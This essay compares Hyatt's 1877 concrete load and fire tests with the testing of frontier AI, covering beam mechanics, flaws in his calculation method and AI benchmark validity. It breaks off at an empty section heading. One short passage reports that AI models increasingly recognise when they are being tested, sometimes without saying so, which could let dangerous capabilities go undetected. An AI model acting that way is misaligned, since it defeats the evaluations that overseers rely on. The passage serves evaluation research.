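# Thaddeus Hyatt's Published Load Tests as a Model for Testing Frontier AI

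## Why compare AI testing with concrete tests of 1877?

Thaddeus Hyatt (1816–1901) was an American inventor who made his fortune from iron-and-glass panels that let daylight into cellars under city pavements. In 1877, while living mainly in England, he printed a book of load and fire tests on concrete with iron embedded in it, now called reinforced concrete. A load test puts a measured weight on a beam, slab or arch and records how it bends or breaks. Popular history credits Hyatt's book with sparing builders much dangerous guesswork. Companies and governments now hope for a similar benefit from testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which is to find out what a system does wrong before many people rely on it. How much can public, repeatable tests reveal about an AI system's faults before release, and how much will people still learn only from failures afterwards?

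Spofford (1913), in a biographical sketch, traced Hyatt's work to his interest in fire and wrote that Hyatt saw early that the bare iron in so-called fireproof buildings was not fireproof. In *Portland-Cement-Concrete, Combined with Iron, As a Building Material*, which the American Concrete Institute reprinted in 1976, Hyatt gave his object as "cheaper and more reliable fireproof constructions". To build them, he had to know how iron and concrete carried a load together.

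### What the iron does

A weight on the middle of a beam that rests on two supports makes the beam sag. Sagging squeezes the upper part (compression) and stretches the lower part (tension). The neutral axis, between the two, is neither squeezed nor stretched. In a plain rectangular beam that has not cracked, the neutral axis is at about mid-depth, and stress (force per unit of area) grows steadily with distance from it. The tension at the bottom edge therefore roughly equals the compression at the top edge.

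Concrete resists compression far better than tension. For *Why Does Concrete Need Reinforcement?*, Hillhouse (2018) cast two cylinders from the same batch, crushed one and hung weights from the other. The first broke at about 1,000 pounds, the second at about 80. *Engineering Wonders of the World* gives a ratio of roughly ten to one for concrete in general and concludes that a plain concrete beam leaves nine-tenths of its compressive strength unused. When the bottom edge reaches its limit in tension and cracks, the top edge is at only about a tenth of its limit in compression. Because the crack leaves a shallower beam to carry the same load, the stress just above it rises and the crack runs upward. When Hillhouse put a plain beam in a press, this happened almost at once.

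An iron bar near the bottom changes the outcome. Hyatt called such a bar a tie. Once the concrete around it has cracked, the tie pulls across the gap while the concrete above pushes, and this pair of equal and opposite forces resists the bending. The bending moment M that the pair can resist is

M = T × z

where T is the force in the tie and z is the vertical distance from the tie to the centre of the push in the concrete above. A bar near the bottom has a long z and a bar at mid-depth a short one, so the same iron does much more good low down.

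All of this depends on the concrete gripping the bar, because a bar that slides takes up little of the pull. In his 1878 patent, *Improvement in Composition Floors, Roofs, Pavements, &c*, Hyatt insisted that the tie hold to the concrete along practically its whole length. He preferred thin, flat bars for their large surface, and wanted them studded, roughened or threaded on cross-wires. He also reported that the proportion of iron decided whether a beam snapped like cast iron or bent first like wrought iron.

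Hillhouse's second beam, with threaded steel rods cast into its lower part, carried far more than the plain one, and cracks opened visibly before it failed. For anyone standing on the floor, that warning may matter more than the extra strength. Some cracking is normal in reinforced concrete, because steel has to stretch before it can pull, and often the concrete must crack before the steel can carry its share of the load.

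### How builders worked before Hyatt's book

Builders were embedding iron in concrete well before anyone published an account of the forces involved. William Wilkinson, an English builder, put it in the stretched part of a floor in 1854. *Reinforced Concrete Buildings* lists several patents from around 1870. One, for the French gardener Joseph Monier, describes an iron skeleton covered with cement. Another, from 1871 in the name of Brannon, is for wirework that would help concrete against "transverse and tensile strains". Hyatt patented a floor the same year. The idea that iron could supply the tensile strength concrete lacked was therefore already known, but a patent can describe an arrangement of materials without giving the load it will bear.

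Nineteenth-century builders might use even the word "concrete" for any mixture of binder and aggregate (sand, gravel or broken stone) that would harden (Wermiel 2009, *California Concrete, 1876-1906*). Wermiel discusses three early reinforced floors: the French Vaux system and the English systems of Matthew Allen and Wilkinson. Only Allen's contained Portland cement, the strong manufactured cement on which Hyatt's results depended. So one firm's success with "concrete" was poor evidence about another firm's.

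*Experimental Cultures in Early Concrete Construction* (Stegmann, 2015) describes many of the early users of concrete in Germany as ordinary craftsmen who proceeded by trial and error, worked locally and published nothing, so what one of them learned stayed in his district. In the 1860s the Berlin architect W. A. Becker gathered the trade's recipes into a handbook. Some of them contradicted one another, and they gave gravel sizes as loosely as "up to the size of a bean, pea or hazelnut". Customers understandably came to regard concrete as unreliable.

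There were exceptions. François Coignet in France ran systematic experiments and showed his work at the world's fairs of 1862 and 1867. In the 1870s the German firm Dyckerhoff & Widmann broke series of concrete pipes to find the best mixture and profile. It defined its sand by the mesh of the sieve, which made it possible to compare results.

The engineer H. Kempton Dyson wrote in 1922 that the pioneers of reinforced concrete worked with "next to no calculation" but tested slabs and beams to destruction, then sized their buildings roughly from the results. He knew of no attempt at a method of calculation earlier than the one in Hyatt's book.

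### The claim about Hyatt, and what counts as trial and error

The popular account, which many readers will first meet in an online encyclopaedia, makes a stronger claim than Dyson does. According to this account, Hyatt's work played a major part in making concrete construction a proven science, and without it the technology might have had to advance by more dangerous trial and error. Supporting a claim about what would have happened without Hyatt requires evidence of who read his book, what they built, and what kept failing afterwards. Dyson's recollection is already a reason for caution, because it describes test beams being broken both before and after 1877.

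It also shows that testing can involve trial and error. *Put to the Test*, by the sociologists Stark and Marres, defines a test as an orchestrated attempt to reveal properties or capacities that may be unknown. Breaking a beam, changing the iron and breaking another fits that definition, and it is also trial and error. But it matters where the errors happen. A beam that fails in a testing machine wastes some cement, some iron and a few days' work. Engineers may learn just as much if the same beam fails in a warehouse, but the people underneath could be injured or killed.

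Not everyone thinks the aim should be to move errors out of use. In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that learning and recovering from error is usually a better strategy than trying to prevent harm, though he allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. He had already defended risk-taking in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which he took as a sign that risk is part of life.

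This is partly right, because a test bench reveals only the failures that somebody thought to provoke, while daily use combines loads, neglect and bad workmanship in ways that nobody planned. But even if a city can rebuild a collapsed bridge, the people who were on it may not recover. There seems to be little reason to discover a dangerous error in use when a bench test could expose it. The serious disagreement is over how many such errors bench tests can expose.

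From here on, "trial and error" means finding out that a design is unsafe from failures of buildings or systems already in use.

### The same question for AI

An AI model is a computer program, and most today have learned from data instead of having their rules written by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its day. General-purpose means that one model can draft a letter, answer a chemistry question and write software. A frontier AI system is such a model plus the software it acts through. Depending on that software, the same model may only produce text in a chat window, or it may run as an agent that browses the web and executes code.

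Deployment makes an AI system available to users for real-world use and corresponds to opening a building.

An evaluation is any organised test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues' definition covers assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or possible impacts, before or after deployment. A team that spends a week trying to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions is running an evaluation, and so is a researcher who measures whether office workers do better with the model than without it.

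A benchmark is narrower than an evaluation. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems. People in the industry tend to treat the two as the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "evals", the usual shorthand for evaluations, most often means benchmarks, and warns that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks.

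In a typical benchmark run, a program sends the model one question at a time, along with instructions and perhaps some tools and a time limit. It compares each answer with a key or has another language model grade it against written criteria, then averages the scores. The instructions, tools, limits and scoring code make up the test harness, and they can change the result a good deal.

An AI test measures a model together with its harness and the way the model is served. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives several examples of how this affects results. The paper is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Testing a model with instructions that suit it badly reveals little about what it could do with better ones. Two companies can serve the same model with materially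 different capabilities. Answers can vary between identical runs even when the tester sets the model's deliberate randomness to zero.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies, because nobody can test a system on every possible input or in every condition of deployment. Testers have to judge the rest from a sample. Hyatt had to do the same, because the beams he broke could not be the ones people would later stand on.

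### What has to carry over

Hyatt's tests can serve as a model for testing AI only if an AI test produces a measurement, the tester publishes it, someone else can repeat it, and the results from the specimen justify conclusions about the system in use.

Much of what is called testing isn't measurement. In the later nineteenth century, concrete companies liked to photograph their arches under towering loads, sometimes with people on top. Stegmann says that many of these demonstrations, staged mainly to persuade customers and officials, yielded very little knowledge, partly because no two were comparable. An AI developer's selection of its model's impressive answers has the same weakness. A score is better, provided it comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, as the International Network recommends.

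Stegmann's local craftsmen had no published results. Publication is also a matter of degree. Hyatt's own book was for private circulation, and a printed result may not reach the people who need it.

To repeat a concrete test, another builder needs to know the cement, the sand, the shape and position of the iron, and how the load was applied. For AI tests, the equivalent list in the International Network's guidance includes the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, the scoring settings, and full logs of inputs and outputs. On this point AI testing may be closer to Becker's beans and hazelnuts than to a modern materials laboratory. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices to support valid, transparent and reproducible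 AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

The step from specimen to use is the hardest of these to secure, and it can fail in two ways. The test may not measure the quality it is supposed to measure, which is a failure of construct validity. Or it may measure that quality correctly, but under conditions too different from real ones, which is a failure of external validity. The breaking weight of a beam is a fairly direct measure of strength, so with concrete most of the doubt is about whether the result holds for a longer span, a careless mix, or a beam that has been through twenty winters. Mechanics helps with this because someone who understands T × z can, within limits, calculate what a deeper beam should carry instead of having to break one.

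With AI, it is uncertain both what a test measures and how well its results predict performance in use. A good score on medical exam questions might reflect medical reasoning or familiarity with exams. Neither is enough to establish how the model will respond when a frightened patient describes the wrong symptom first. Nobody has a formula for predicting that from the score that is nearly as dependable as the one for beams.

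The plainest difference between concrete beams and AI models is that publishing a test can affect how models score on it later. Hyatt could print the load that broke a beam without making the next beam of the same design any stronger. But AI models learn from text, and if published test questions get into a model's training data, its score can rise without a matching gain in ability, a problem known as contamination. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk, though this limits what can be published and makes the test harder for others to repeat.

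A model may also detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Checking the model's output for remarks about being tested can miss this, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

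## What did Hyatt test, and what did he publish?

Hyatt was a lawyer by training. In a later patent, *Improvement in Illuminating-Roofs and Roof-Pavements*, he dated the first of his pavement panels to 1845. The panels sold well enough for him to leave the business to managers, and in the 1850s he put much of his time and money into keeping slavery out of Kansas. When a US Senate committee called him to testify about the militant abolitionist John Brown, he refused and spent thirteen and a half weeks in a Washington prison. Spofford writes that he received friends there and continued the campaign.

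Hyatt also paid for his experiments on fireproof floors himself. Two things seem to have led him to concrete. He already used Portland cement with iron in his gratings, and Spofford thinks this persuaded him that the combination was strong and resisted fire. Wermiel found that he had also read about two French floors of iron and concrete in a well-known book by the engineer William Fairbairn.

One common type of French floor had rolled iron I-beams embedded in concrete. An I-beam has flat strips called flanges along its top and bottom, joined by an upright plate called the web. When the beam bends, the top flange is compressed and the bottom flange is stretched. The American Architect and Building News, a Boston trade paper, explained Hyatt's reasoning in its review of his book on 12 January 1878. The concrete around the beam could resist compression by itself. If it also gripped the bottom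 flange as firmly as the web did, a builder could leave out the web and the top flange and keep only the bottom strip. The reviewer thought such a floor would need about a third of the iron used in a floor of brick arches on iron beams.

### The beams and the man who broke them

According to *Reinforced Concrete Buildings*, Hyatt had a beam tested in New York in September 1855, under the general supervision of R. G. Hatfield. The beam was about nine inches square and built of brick, with an iron rod running through holes in the lowest part of the bricks. The more important tests took place between 1874 and 1877 in London, where David Kirkaldy broke beams that Hyatt had made.

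Kirkaldy had been chief draughtsman at Robert Napier's Vulcan Foundry in Glasgow. Between 1858 and 1861 he ran a long series of load tests on wrought iron and steel for Napier and published the results. The Institution of Civil Engineers, in *Kirkaldy Testing Works*, dates his London works to 1866 and credits him with the world's first effective testing machine for construction materials.

Hyatt could have tested the beams himself, but he sent them to Kirkaldy, whose business was testing and who didn't sell floors, to measure their breaking loads. In today's terms, Kirkaldy was a third-party evaluator, a tester who is neither the developer nor the customer of the thing tested. His independence protected the measurements, but it couldn't correct for beams he never received, and Hyatt still decided which beams to make and which results to print.

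According to Spofford, Hyatt studied the strength of concrete beams containing rods and bars, the stiffness of concrete, how fast heat travels through it, how whole floors withstand fire, and what happens when cold water hits red-hot concrete. He also compared the cost of solid floors containing only ties with that of floors containing complete iron beams. Spofford reproduced drawings of some of Kirkaldy's specimens, which combined iron and concrete in many ways.

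Trying many arrangements let Hyatt correct what theory alone would have suggested. He wrote in his 1878 patent that flat bars worked best in practice when stood on edge and threaded on cross-wires into a gridiron. He acknowledged that the same bar laid on its side would, in theory, resist more bending because it sits lower in the beam. The Boston reviewer gave one reason for standing the bars on edge, that the concrete protects them better that way.

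The experiments also led him to bend some of the bars upwards and, in some beams, to fix a piece of iron rigidly to the tie as a "shear member". Shear is the tendency of one part of a beam to slide past the part next to it. Near the supports it can open slanting cracks in the concrete, and a straight bar along the bottom crosses such a crack only at its lower end. A bar that slopes upwards crosses the crack higher up and helps to hold the two sides together. Builders still bend or add steel near the supports for this reason.

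### What Hyatt concluded

Spofford drew seven conclusions from the book. Two are that a fireproof building needs fireproof material all around its iron beams and that Portland cement concrete is such a material. Three concern how iron and concrete work together. Concrete grips iron firmly enough to use the iron's full strength, the two materials expand almost equally when heated, and concrete is about one-twentieth as stiff as wrought iron. To the conclusion about grip, Hyatt added that the combination costs much less than concrete with complete iron beams.

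The remaining two look more like forecasts than findings. Hyatt expected tall concrete chimneys with iron inside to be lighter, cheaper and stronger than unprotected ones. He also expected concrete bridges to withstand the weather, need no paint and probably cost less to repair. Kirkaldy's machine could not have tested any of this, and a few years of load tests on beams don't show how a bridge will hold up after forty years of rain.

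The conclusion about grip, that a bar will reach its full strength before it pulls loose, depends on the kind of bar. Hyatt did not trust plain smooth iron to hold. *Reinforced Concrete Buildings* quotes an English patent he took out in 1874 for a tie shaped to grip the surrounding material, so that the load reached both at the same instant. Simple geometry explains his preference for thin bars. A flat bar 2 inches by ¼ inch has the same cross-sectional area as a square bar about 0.7 inches on each side, but its perimeter is 4.5 inches instead of 2.8, which gives the concrete about 60 per cent more surface to hold.

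Equal expansion matters because a 20-foot iron bar lengthens by roughly a sixth of an inch when it warms by 100 degrees Fahrenheit. If the concrete around it stayed the same length, the bar would have to slide or the concrete would have to crack. Hyatt's measurements showed practically no difference between the two materials, which the Boston reviewer called "a remarkable coincidence". The measurements covered a range of 180 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit, since that is the difference between the freezing and boiling points of water. That range is wide enough for seasonal temperature changes, but the underside of a floor in a fire gets far hotter, and the measurements could not show that the two materials would keep expanding equally up to red heat.

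### The calculation in the book

Anyone who wanted to build a floor different from the ones Kirkaldy had broken needed a method of calculation. Dyson describes the method in Hyatt's book as merely sketched, and suspects that it was the work of Thomas Rickett of Birmingham, a former employee of the London and North-Western Railway whose help Hyatt acknowledged.

The method treats the concrete beam as if it were an iron beam with most of the iron removed. It puts the neutral axis at mid-depth and assumes that all the concrete above it is in compression and the tie takes all the tension. Hyatt assumed the concrete would crush at 2,000 pounds per square inch. Because compression is greatest at the top edge and falls to zero at the neutral axis, he used an average stress of 1,000.

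Take an invented beam 10 inches wide and 12 inches deep, with the centre of the tie 11 inches below the top:

- The concrete above mid-depth has an area of 10 × 6 = 60 square inches. At 1,000 pounds per square inch it can push with 60,000 pounds, so the tie must be able to pull with 60,000 pounds.
- The method places the centre of the push halfway down the compressed part, 3 inches below the top. The tie is 11 − 3 = 8 inches below that.
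- The bending moment the beam can resist is 60,000 × 8 = 480,000 inch-pounds.
- A load W spread evenly over a span L, with the beam resting on its two ends, produces a greatest bending moment of W × L ÷ 8. With a span of 10 feet, or 120 inches, W is 8 × 480,000 ÷ 120 = 32,000 pounds. That includes the beam's own weight, which is a little over 1,200 pounds.

Dyson noticed an inconsistency in the second step. An average of half the crushing stress makes sense if the stress falls in a straight line from the top edge to the neutral axis. But then most of the push is near the top, and its centre is a third of the way down rather than halfway. With that correction, the distance to the tie in the invented beam would be 9 inches and the load 36,000 pounds. The error made Hyatt's answer lower, which is the safer direction.

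His placing of the neutral axis is a more serious problem. In a beam whose concrete has cracked on the stretched side, the neutral axis moves to wherever the push above it equals the pull in the tie. Its position therefore depends on how much iron there is and how stiff the iron is. Call the width b, the depth to the tie d, the depth to the neutral axis x, the area of iron A, and the stiffness of iron divided by that of concrete n. If the stress at the top edge is c, the push is the average stress times the area under compression, ½ × c × b × x. Stretching and squeezing both grow in proportion to the distance from the neutral axis. The iron therefore stretches (d − x) ÷ x times as much as the top edge shortens and, being n times as stiff, carries a stress of n × c × (d − x) ÷ x. Multiplying that by A gives the pull. Setting push equal to pull, c cancels out and leaves

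½ × b × x² = n × A × (d − x)

Suppose the invented beam has 1.2 square inches of iron, enough to supply the 60,000 pounds if each square inch can hold 50,000 pounds. The next table shows the load at which the stress at the top edge reaches 2,000 pounds per square inch, for three values of n.

| Method | Neutral axis below top (inches) | Push in concrete (pounds) | Push to tie (inches) | Load on 10-foot span (pounds) |
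|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt's rule | 6.0 | 60,000 | 8.0 | 32,000 |
| Cracked beam, n = 20 | 5.3 | 52,500 | 9.2 | 32,400 |
| Cracked beam, n = 10 | 4.1 | 40,800 | 9.6 | 26,200 |
| Cracked beam, n = 1 | 1.5 | 15,100 | 10.5 | 10,600 |

These loads are for comparison only. Wrought iron starts to stretch permanently well below 50,000 pounds per square inch, so a real beam with this little iron would probably fail at a lower load. *Reinforced Concrete*, an early engineering text, estimates that the straight-line assumption overstates the stress at the top edge by about 10 per cent at working loads and 25 per cent at breaking.

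Even so, with n at 20, Hyatt's rule gives almost the same load as the cracked-beam calculation, because it makes the push too large and its distance from the tie too short by nearly equal amounts. Someone who checked the rule against a few broken beams of this kind might well have thought it sound. But the rule keeps the neutral axis at mid-depth however much iron the beam contains. With half the iron and n still at 20, the axis would be at 4.1 inches, and the rule would overstate what the concrete could contribute.

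### One to twenty, or no difference?

The value of n that Hyatt believed in therefore matters, but the two engineers who described his book disagree about it. Spofford's list gives a ratio of 1 to 20 between the stiffness of concrete and that of wrought iron. According to Dyson, Rickett and Hyatt realised that the neutral axis might move if the two materials deformed differently under the same stress, so they measured the deformation. They found no difference between wrought iron and cement, which Dyson put down to rough apparatus, and then assumed that concrete behaved in the same way.

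Both accounts could be right. The experiment Dyson describes compared iron with cement, while Spofford's ratio of 20 is for concrete, so the book may contain two separate measurements. But the calculation Dyson describes does not use that ratio. According to the book, equal stiffness served "to keep the neutral axis at the central line of the beam" and put all the tension on the tie.

Those two consequences don't hold at the same time. Equal stiffness keeps the axis in the middle of an uncracked beam, because the iron behaves like a little more concrete, but the concrete below the axis then carries most of the tension. Once the concrete has cracked and the tie carries all the tension, the last row of the table applies, and the axis rises to within 1.5 inches of the top. Keeping the axis at mid-depth with n equal to 1 would require a tie with an area of 36 square inches, almost a third of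 the beam's cross-section.

The measured ratio of 1 was also wrong. Steel today is commonly seven to ten times as stiff as ordinary concrete, so a ratio of 20 is high but roughly right for a weaker Victorian mix, while a ratio of 1 is far off. The instrument was too coarse to register the difference in stiffness, and Rickett and Hyatt built a rule on the result that there was none. This error does not affect Kirkaldy's breaking loads, because he could correctly measure the weight that broke a beam even if Hyatt misunderstood how the beam had carried it.

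Hyatt seems to have still trusted the method in 1883. In his patent of that year, *Concrete Floor, Roof, &c*, he wrote that builders should size the ties by the rule used for flanged iron beams, and he referred readers to the 1877 book for worked examples.

### Ten hours over a furnace

A fire test impressed the Boston reviewer most. Hyatt made a concrete slab 6 feet long, 2 feet wide and between 7 and 8 inches thick, containing seven flat iron bars. He laid it across a furnace with 5 feet of its length unsupported, and loaded it with an average of 300 pounds per square foot, more than a dense crowd would weigh. He kept the furnace going for ten hours, and for the last five the underside of the slab was red-hot. By the end the slab had sagged a fraction of an inch. Hyatt then had a pump throw cold water against the hot underside, as a fire brigade's hose might, and took the load off. Once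 the slab had cooled, the sag had disappeared and the concrete appeared uninjured.

In a second trial, he left the load in place throughout. The slab sagged as before, then returned to its original level as it cooled, lifting the load.

This was a demanding fire test for the 1870s. It combined heat, weight and sudden cooling, the things most likely to act on a floor in a burning building, and Hyatt repeated it under a harder condition. The slab probably recovered because most of its sag came from uneven heating rather than damage. The hot underside of a slab expands more than the cooler top, so the slab bows down towards the fire and straightens when the temperatures even out.

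It is harder to say how close the slab came to breaking. The load on the unsupported 5 feet was 3,000 pounds, and the concrete added less than 1,000. If the slab was only 7 inches thick, with the bars centred an inch from the bottom and strong enough to match the concrete, its cold breaking load by Hyatt's rule was over 47,000 pounds. On that estimate, the slab carried less than a tenth of what it could have carried cold, so it could have lost a great deal of strength in the furnace and still held up its load. Loading the cooled slab until it broke would have revealed a loss of strength that could not be seen by looking at it, but the review mentions no such test.

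The span was also short. For a given temperature difference between a slab's two sides, the bowing grows with the square of the span, so the same slab spanning 15 feet, three times as long, would bow nine times as far. The test showed that a short slab under a realistic load had survived a severe fire. To predict how a long floor would behave, an engineer would have needed a test in another furnace or a better theory.

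Hyatt also used the system in his own building at 9 Farringdon Road, London, in 1876. Spofford, who visited the building and found it still in use, writes that Hyatt lit a fire inside to convince others that it was fireproof, and that the fire did no material damage. Visitors to this demonstration could see that the floor had survived, but nobody could compare it with the slab over the furnace without knowing the weight on it, the temperature and the length of the fire.

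### Private circulation and a special cement

Hyatt had the book, which fills 48 pages in the American Concrete Institute's reprint, printed at his own expense at Chiswick, west of London. Although it was "printed for private circulation", he had given a copy to the US Patent Office library by the summer of 1878, and he said in his 1883 patent that other libraries in the United States and England also held it. Meanwhile, American architects could read about the fire test in the review. An engineer who knew about the book could probably find it, but it was not on ordinary sale, and no institution was responsible for telling builders about it.

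Hyatt also hoped to make money from his findings. He applied for his American patent on 21 June 1878 and received it on 16 July. *Reinforced Concrete Buildings* describes it as covering practically the entire field of concrete and masonry with iron inside. Anyone could read the patent and the book, but an American who used them to build floors risked a demand for royalties. Hyatt's financial interest also gave him a reason to show his system at its best, which makes it more useful that Kirkaldy carried out the load tests.

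Another person could have repeated some of Hyatt's tests but not others. For the fire test, the usual details of mix, iron and loading were not enough, because Hyatt had used a Portland cement specially prepared to resist fire. The Boston reviewer remarked that he "does not tell us how" he prepared it. If a builder had copied the slab with ordinary cement and it had burst when the water hit it, he could not have known whether the cement was to blame or Hyatt's result was wrong.

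This also weakens the conclusion Spofford recorded, that Portland cement concrete is fireproof, because the slab over the furnace was evidence only for concrete made with one special cement. Wermiel states the finding more carefully, saying that concrete resisted fire if the builder made it with "proper Portland cement".

Hyatt published part of the missing recipe six months after the review, in the 1878 patent. He wrote that adding ten or twelve per cent of sulphur, pyrites (a mineral compound of iron and sulphur) or another sulphur compound was enough to let red-hot concrete withstand cold water. This is very likely the cement used in the fire test, since the pump was there to put cold water on red-hot concrete. But the patent doesn't specify which of these substances went into the slab, how finely Hyatt ground it or how he mixed it in. A reader with both documents could therefore attempt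 the fire test but couldn't be sure of using the same cement.

Hyatt's recipe included pyrites as protection against fire, a rare event, but they might have damaged the concrete in ordinary damp weather. Pyrites can react with air and moisture over the years, making concrete swell and crack, and engineers now try to keep such minerals out. A ten-hour test could not have shown whether this would happen. Somebody would have had to leave slabs outdoors for years and then break them.

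The book's reviewer wrote that Hyatt had promised to publish further experiments, and Hyatt continued testing in 1878 and 1879. Wermiel reports that he then found that a floor with bricks between the ties, covered with cement, was stronger than one of solid concrete.

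## Did Hyatt's report end trial and error in concrete building?

Hyatt's report did not end trial and error in concrete building. It clearly influenced a few builders in San Francisco, and through one of them it reached other American cities. In England it seems to have changed nothing, and engineers in Germany and France developed reliable methods through their own tests. Concrete buildings were still collapsing in the 1900s, despite all this work.

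The lack of effect in England is surprising, because Hyatt lived there, printed the book there and sent his beams to a London laboratory. Outside his own building, the only known English floor based on his ideas also used Matthew Allen's, and its builder probably paid neither man. Cusack (1987), in *Agents of Change*, found that inventions in Britain did not improve substantially on Wilkinson's 1854 patent until the early 1890s, when the French contractor François Hennebique patented reinforcement against shear in beams. Hyatt had tried bent-up bars and shear members some fifteen years earlier. Martin (1912), in *The Properties and Design of Reinforced Concrete*, wrote that British engineers had still done very little experimental research on the material.

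### From Hyatt's book to San Francisco's pavements

Peter H. Jackson was a New York ironworker who had once sold pavement lights in competition with Hyatt. In 1875 he moved to San Francisco and began making Hyatt's panels under Hyatt's patents. Most of the cellars beneath the city's wide pavements were covered in timber, and by the 1880s the city government required owners to replace it. Jackson offered them Hyatt's reinforced concrete slabs, and was probably the first American to do so.

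In late 1883 and early 1884, Jackson ran load tests on three panels. Two had glass lenses set between small iron bars threaded with wires, and the third was solid. All three proved strong enough for pavements and floors. Jackson reported the results to a local engineering society in August 1884 and published an illustrated catalogue the same year. He also wrote that large eastern cities already used such pavements extensively, but no evidence of this has turned up. Frank Kidder, whose pocket-book was a standard reference for American builders, wrote in 1895 that Jackson was the only person he knew of in the country who had used Hyatt's method.

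Jackson invited the architect George W. Percy to watch the tests and lent him his copy of Hyatt's book. The strength of the panels impressed Percy, but he disliked the holes punched in the ties for the cross-wires. The holes removed iron from the part under tension, and threading the wires through them took a lot of labour. For a building in Stockton, California, he asked the concrete contractor Ernest Ransome for something cheaper. Ransome twisted square iron bars, which cost much less and still gave the grip Hyatt had insisted on. The concrete fills the hollows of the twist, so the bar cannot easily slide and grips along its whole length without holes or wires.

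Percy also watched Ransome's own tests in 1884. One used a full-size piece of pavement, a concrete arch 5 feet 6 inches wide with a twisted bar running through each side, near the underside. Percy used the result to write a rule for predicting how much weight would break similar arches. One test is weak evidence for a rule, but this rule was for the kind of arch Ransome was about to build in large numbers. By 1888, 50,000 feet of pavement were in place over San Francisco's cellars, on spans of 10 to 22 feet, without a failure.

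That is a good record but a short one, because the oldest of these pavements was about five years old. Pavements also seldom carry a load that would break them. Starting with pavements was fairly cautious, because a slab that failed would have dropped a few people into a cellar, while a floor that failed could have brought down a building. Percy and Ransome moved on to floors, and by 1891 they had built a museum and a women's dormitory at Stanford University entirely in reinforced concrete.

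Then progress in the region almost stopped. Ransome moved east, where he designed factories and licensed other builders to use his methods, and a 16-storey building in Cincinnati followed in the early 1900s. In San Francisco, the building unions and the sellers of steel and brick opposed concrete, and very few reinforced concrete buildings went up before the earthquake and fire of April 1906. The Stanford museum and dormitory survived largely unharmed, although falling chimneys damaged the dormitory's roof and floors. By mid-1910 the city had issued permits for 132 reinforced concrete buildings. Owners and officials seem to have learned more from how a few real buildings fared than from almost thirty years of published load tests.

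### German tests and the Monier brochure

German builders ran tests separately. In July 1879 the cement works Feege & Gotthard loaded two experimental arches with 4-metre spans at its factory in Offenbach. Later that year it loaded a 16-metre arch at a trade fair in the town and named the outside professionals who had watched. According to Stegmann, these few tests gave little general insight into concrete arches, but a leading building journal discussed them at length and other companies began their own experiments.

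Dyckerhoff & Widmann ran better tests in 1880, when it built five types of arch and loaded them to breaking under three arrangements of weight. Because the firm repeated these arrangements across the five types, readers could see how much an arch's shape mattered. The engineer Friedrich Engesser published the results but stressed that nobody could derive a theory of concrete arches from them.

Gustav Adolf Wayss, a Berlin contractor who worked under Monier's German patent, ran the largest campaign of tests. In the winter of 1886–87 his company and a partner firm tested reinforced arches, roof slabs, pipes, stairs and a wall only 3 centimetres thick. Wayss & Freytag, the company that grew out of the two firms, describes the tests in *The Monier brochure*. The testers loaded each structure until it failed and recorded every stage while engineers, architects and building inspectors watched.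 Wayss published the results in a 128-page brochure in 1887 and gave away 10,000 copies to people in the trade. He had a commercial reason to show his figures to everyone who might order a floor, so they circulated far more widely than Hyatt's, which were available only in a few library copies.

The same motive made people doubt the tests. About a quarter of the brochure describes tests in Berlin, Cologne, Vienna and Breslau (now Wrocław), each certified by neutral experts. Stegmann argues that the companies chose these cities because the Monier licensees had their headquarters there and wanted to astonish local audiences, and that nobody had planned the series to learn as much as possible. The experts could certify that an arch had carried a certain weight, but they could not make the company build a less favourable arch or tell a reader how this one compared with a rival's arch with a different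 span and loading.

Building authorities raised both objections, which are separate problems because even an honest company can produce a result that nobody can compare with others.

### What Koenen's calculation added

The brochure also contained a calculation method that Matthias Koenen, an engineer who worked with Wayss, had published in 1886. Kuban (2019) describes it as the first design theory for reinforced concrete, while Dyson, a British engineer, credited the sketch in Hyatt's book. Koenen made much the same assumptions as Hyatt, placing the neutral axis at mid-depth and having the iron take all the tension. But his version appeared in a professional journal and then in thousands of free brochures, so other engineers could use and correct it, which they gradually did.

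An invented example shows what the calculation added to a bare test result. A slab is 4 inches thick, with the iron centred a third of an inch above the bottom. A strip 1 foot wide carries 150 pounds per square foot, including its own weight, over a span of 6 feet. The greatest bending moment is the load per foot times the square of the span, divided by 8:

150 × 6² ÷ 8 = 675 foot-pounds, or 8,100 inch-pounds

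With the neutral axis at mid-depth and the stress falling in a straight line from the top, the compressive force acts two-thirds of an inch below the top. The iron is 3 inches below that point, so it must carry a tension of 8,100 ÷ 3 = 2,700 pounds. If the designer allows a stress of 10,000 pounds per square inch in the iron, the strip needs 0.27 square inches of iron.

Now suppose a customer wants the same slab to span 9 feet.

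| Span (feet) | Bending moment (inch-pounds) | Pull in iron (pounds) | Iron needed (square inches) | Stress at top of concrete (pounds per square inch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8,100 | 2,700 | 0.27 | 225 |
| 9 | 18,225 | 6,075 | 0.61 | 506 |

A builder working from the 6-foot test alone might reasonably have used 50% more iron for a span 50% longer. The stress in the iron would then have been 15,000 pounds per square inch instead of 10,000, and he might not have noticed until the floor was in use. By calculating the stresses, he could have found this out before pouring any concrete. He would also have found that the stress at the top of the concrete had more than doubled, which a builder thinking only about iron could easily miss.

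The method still depended on tests for the strength of the iron and the concrete, and its assumption about the neutral axis was wrong for most beams. It reduced the number of floors that people had to break, but they still had to break some.

### Building ahead of the theory

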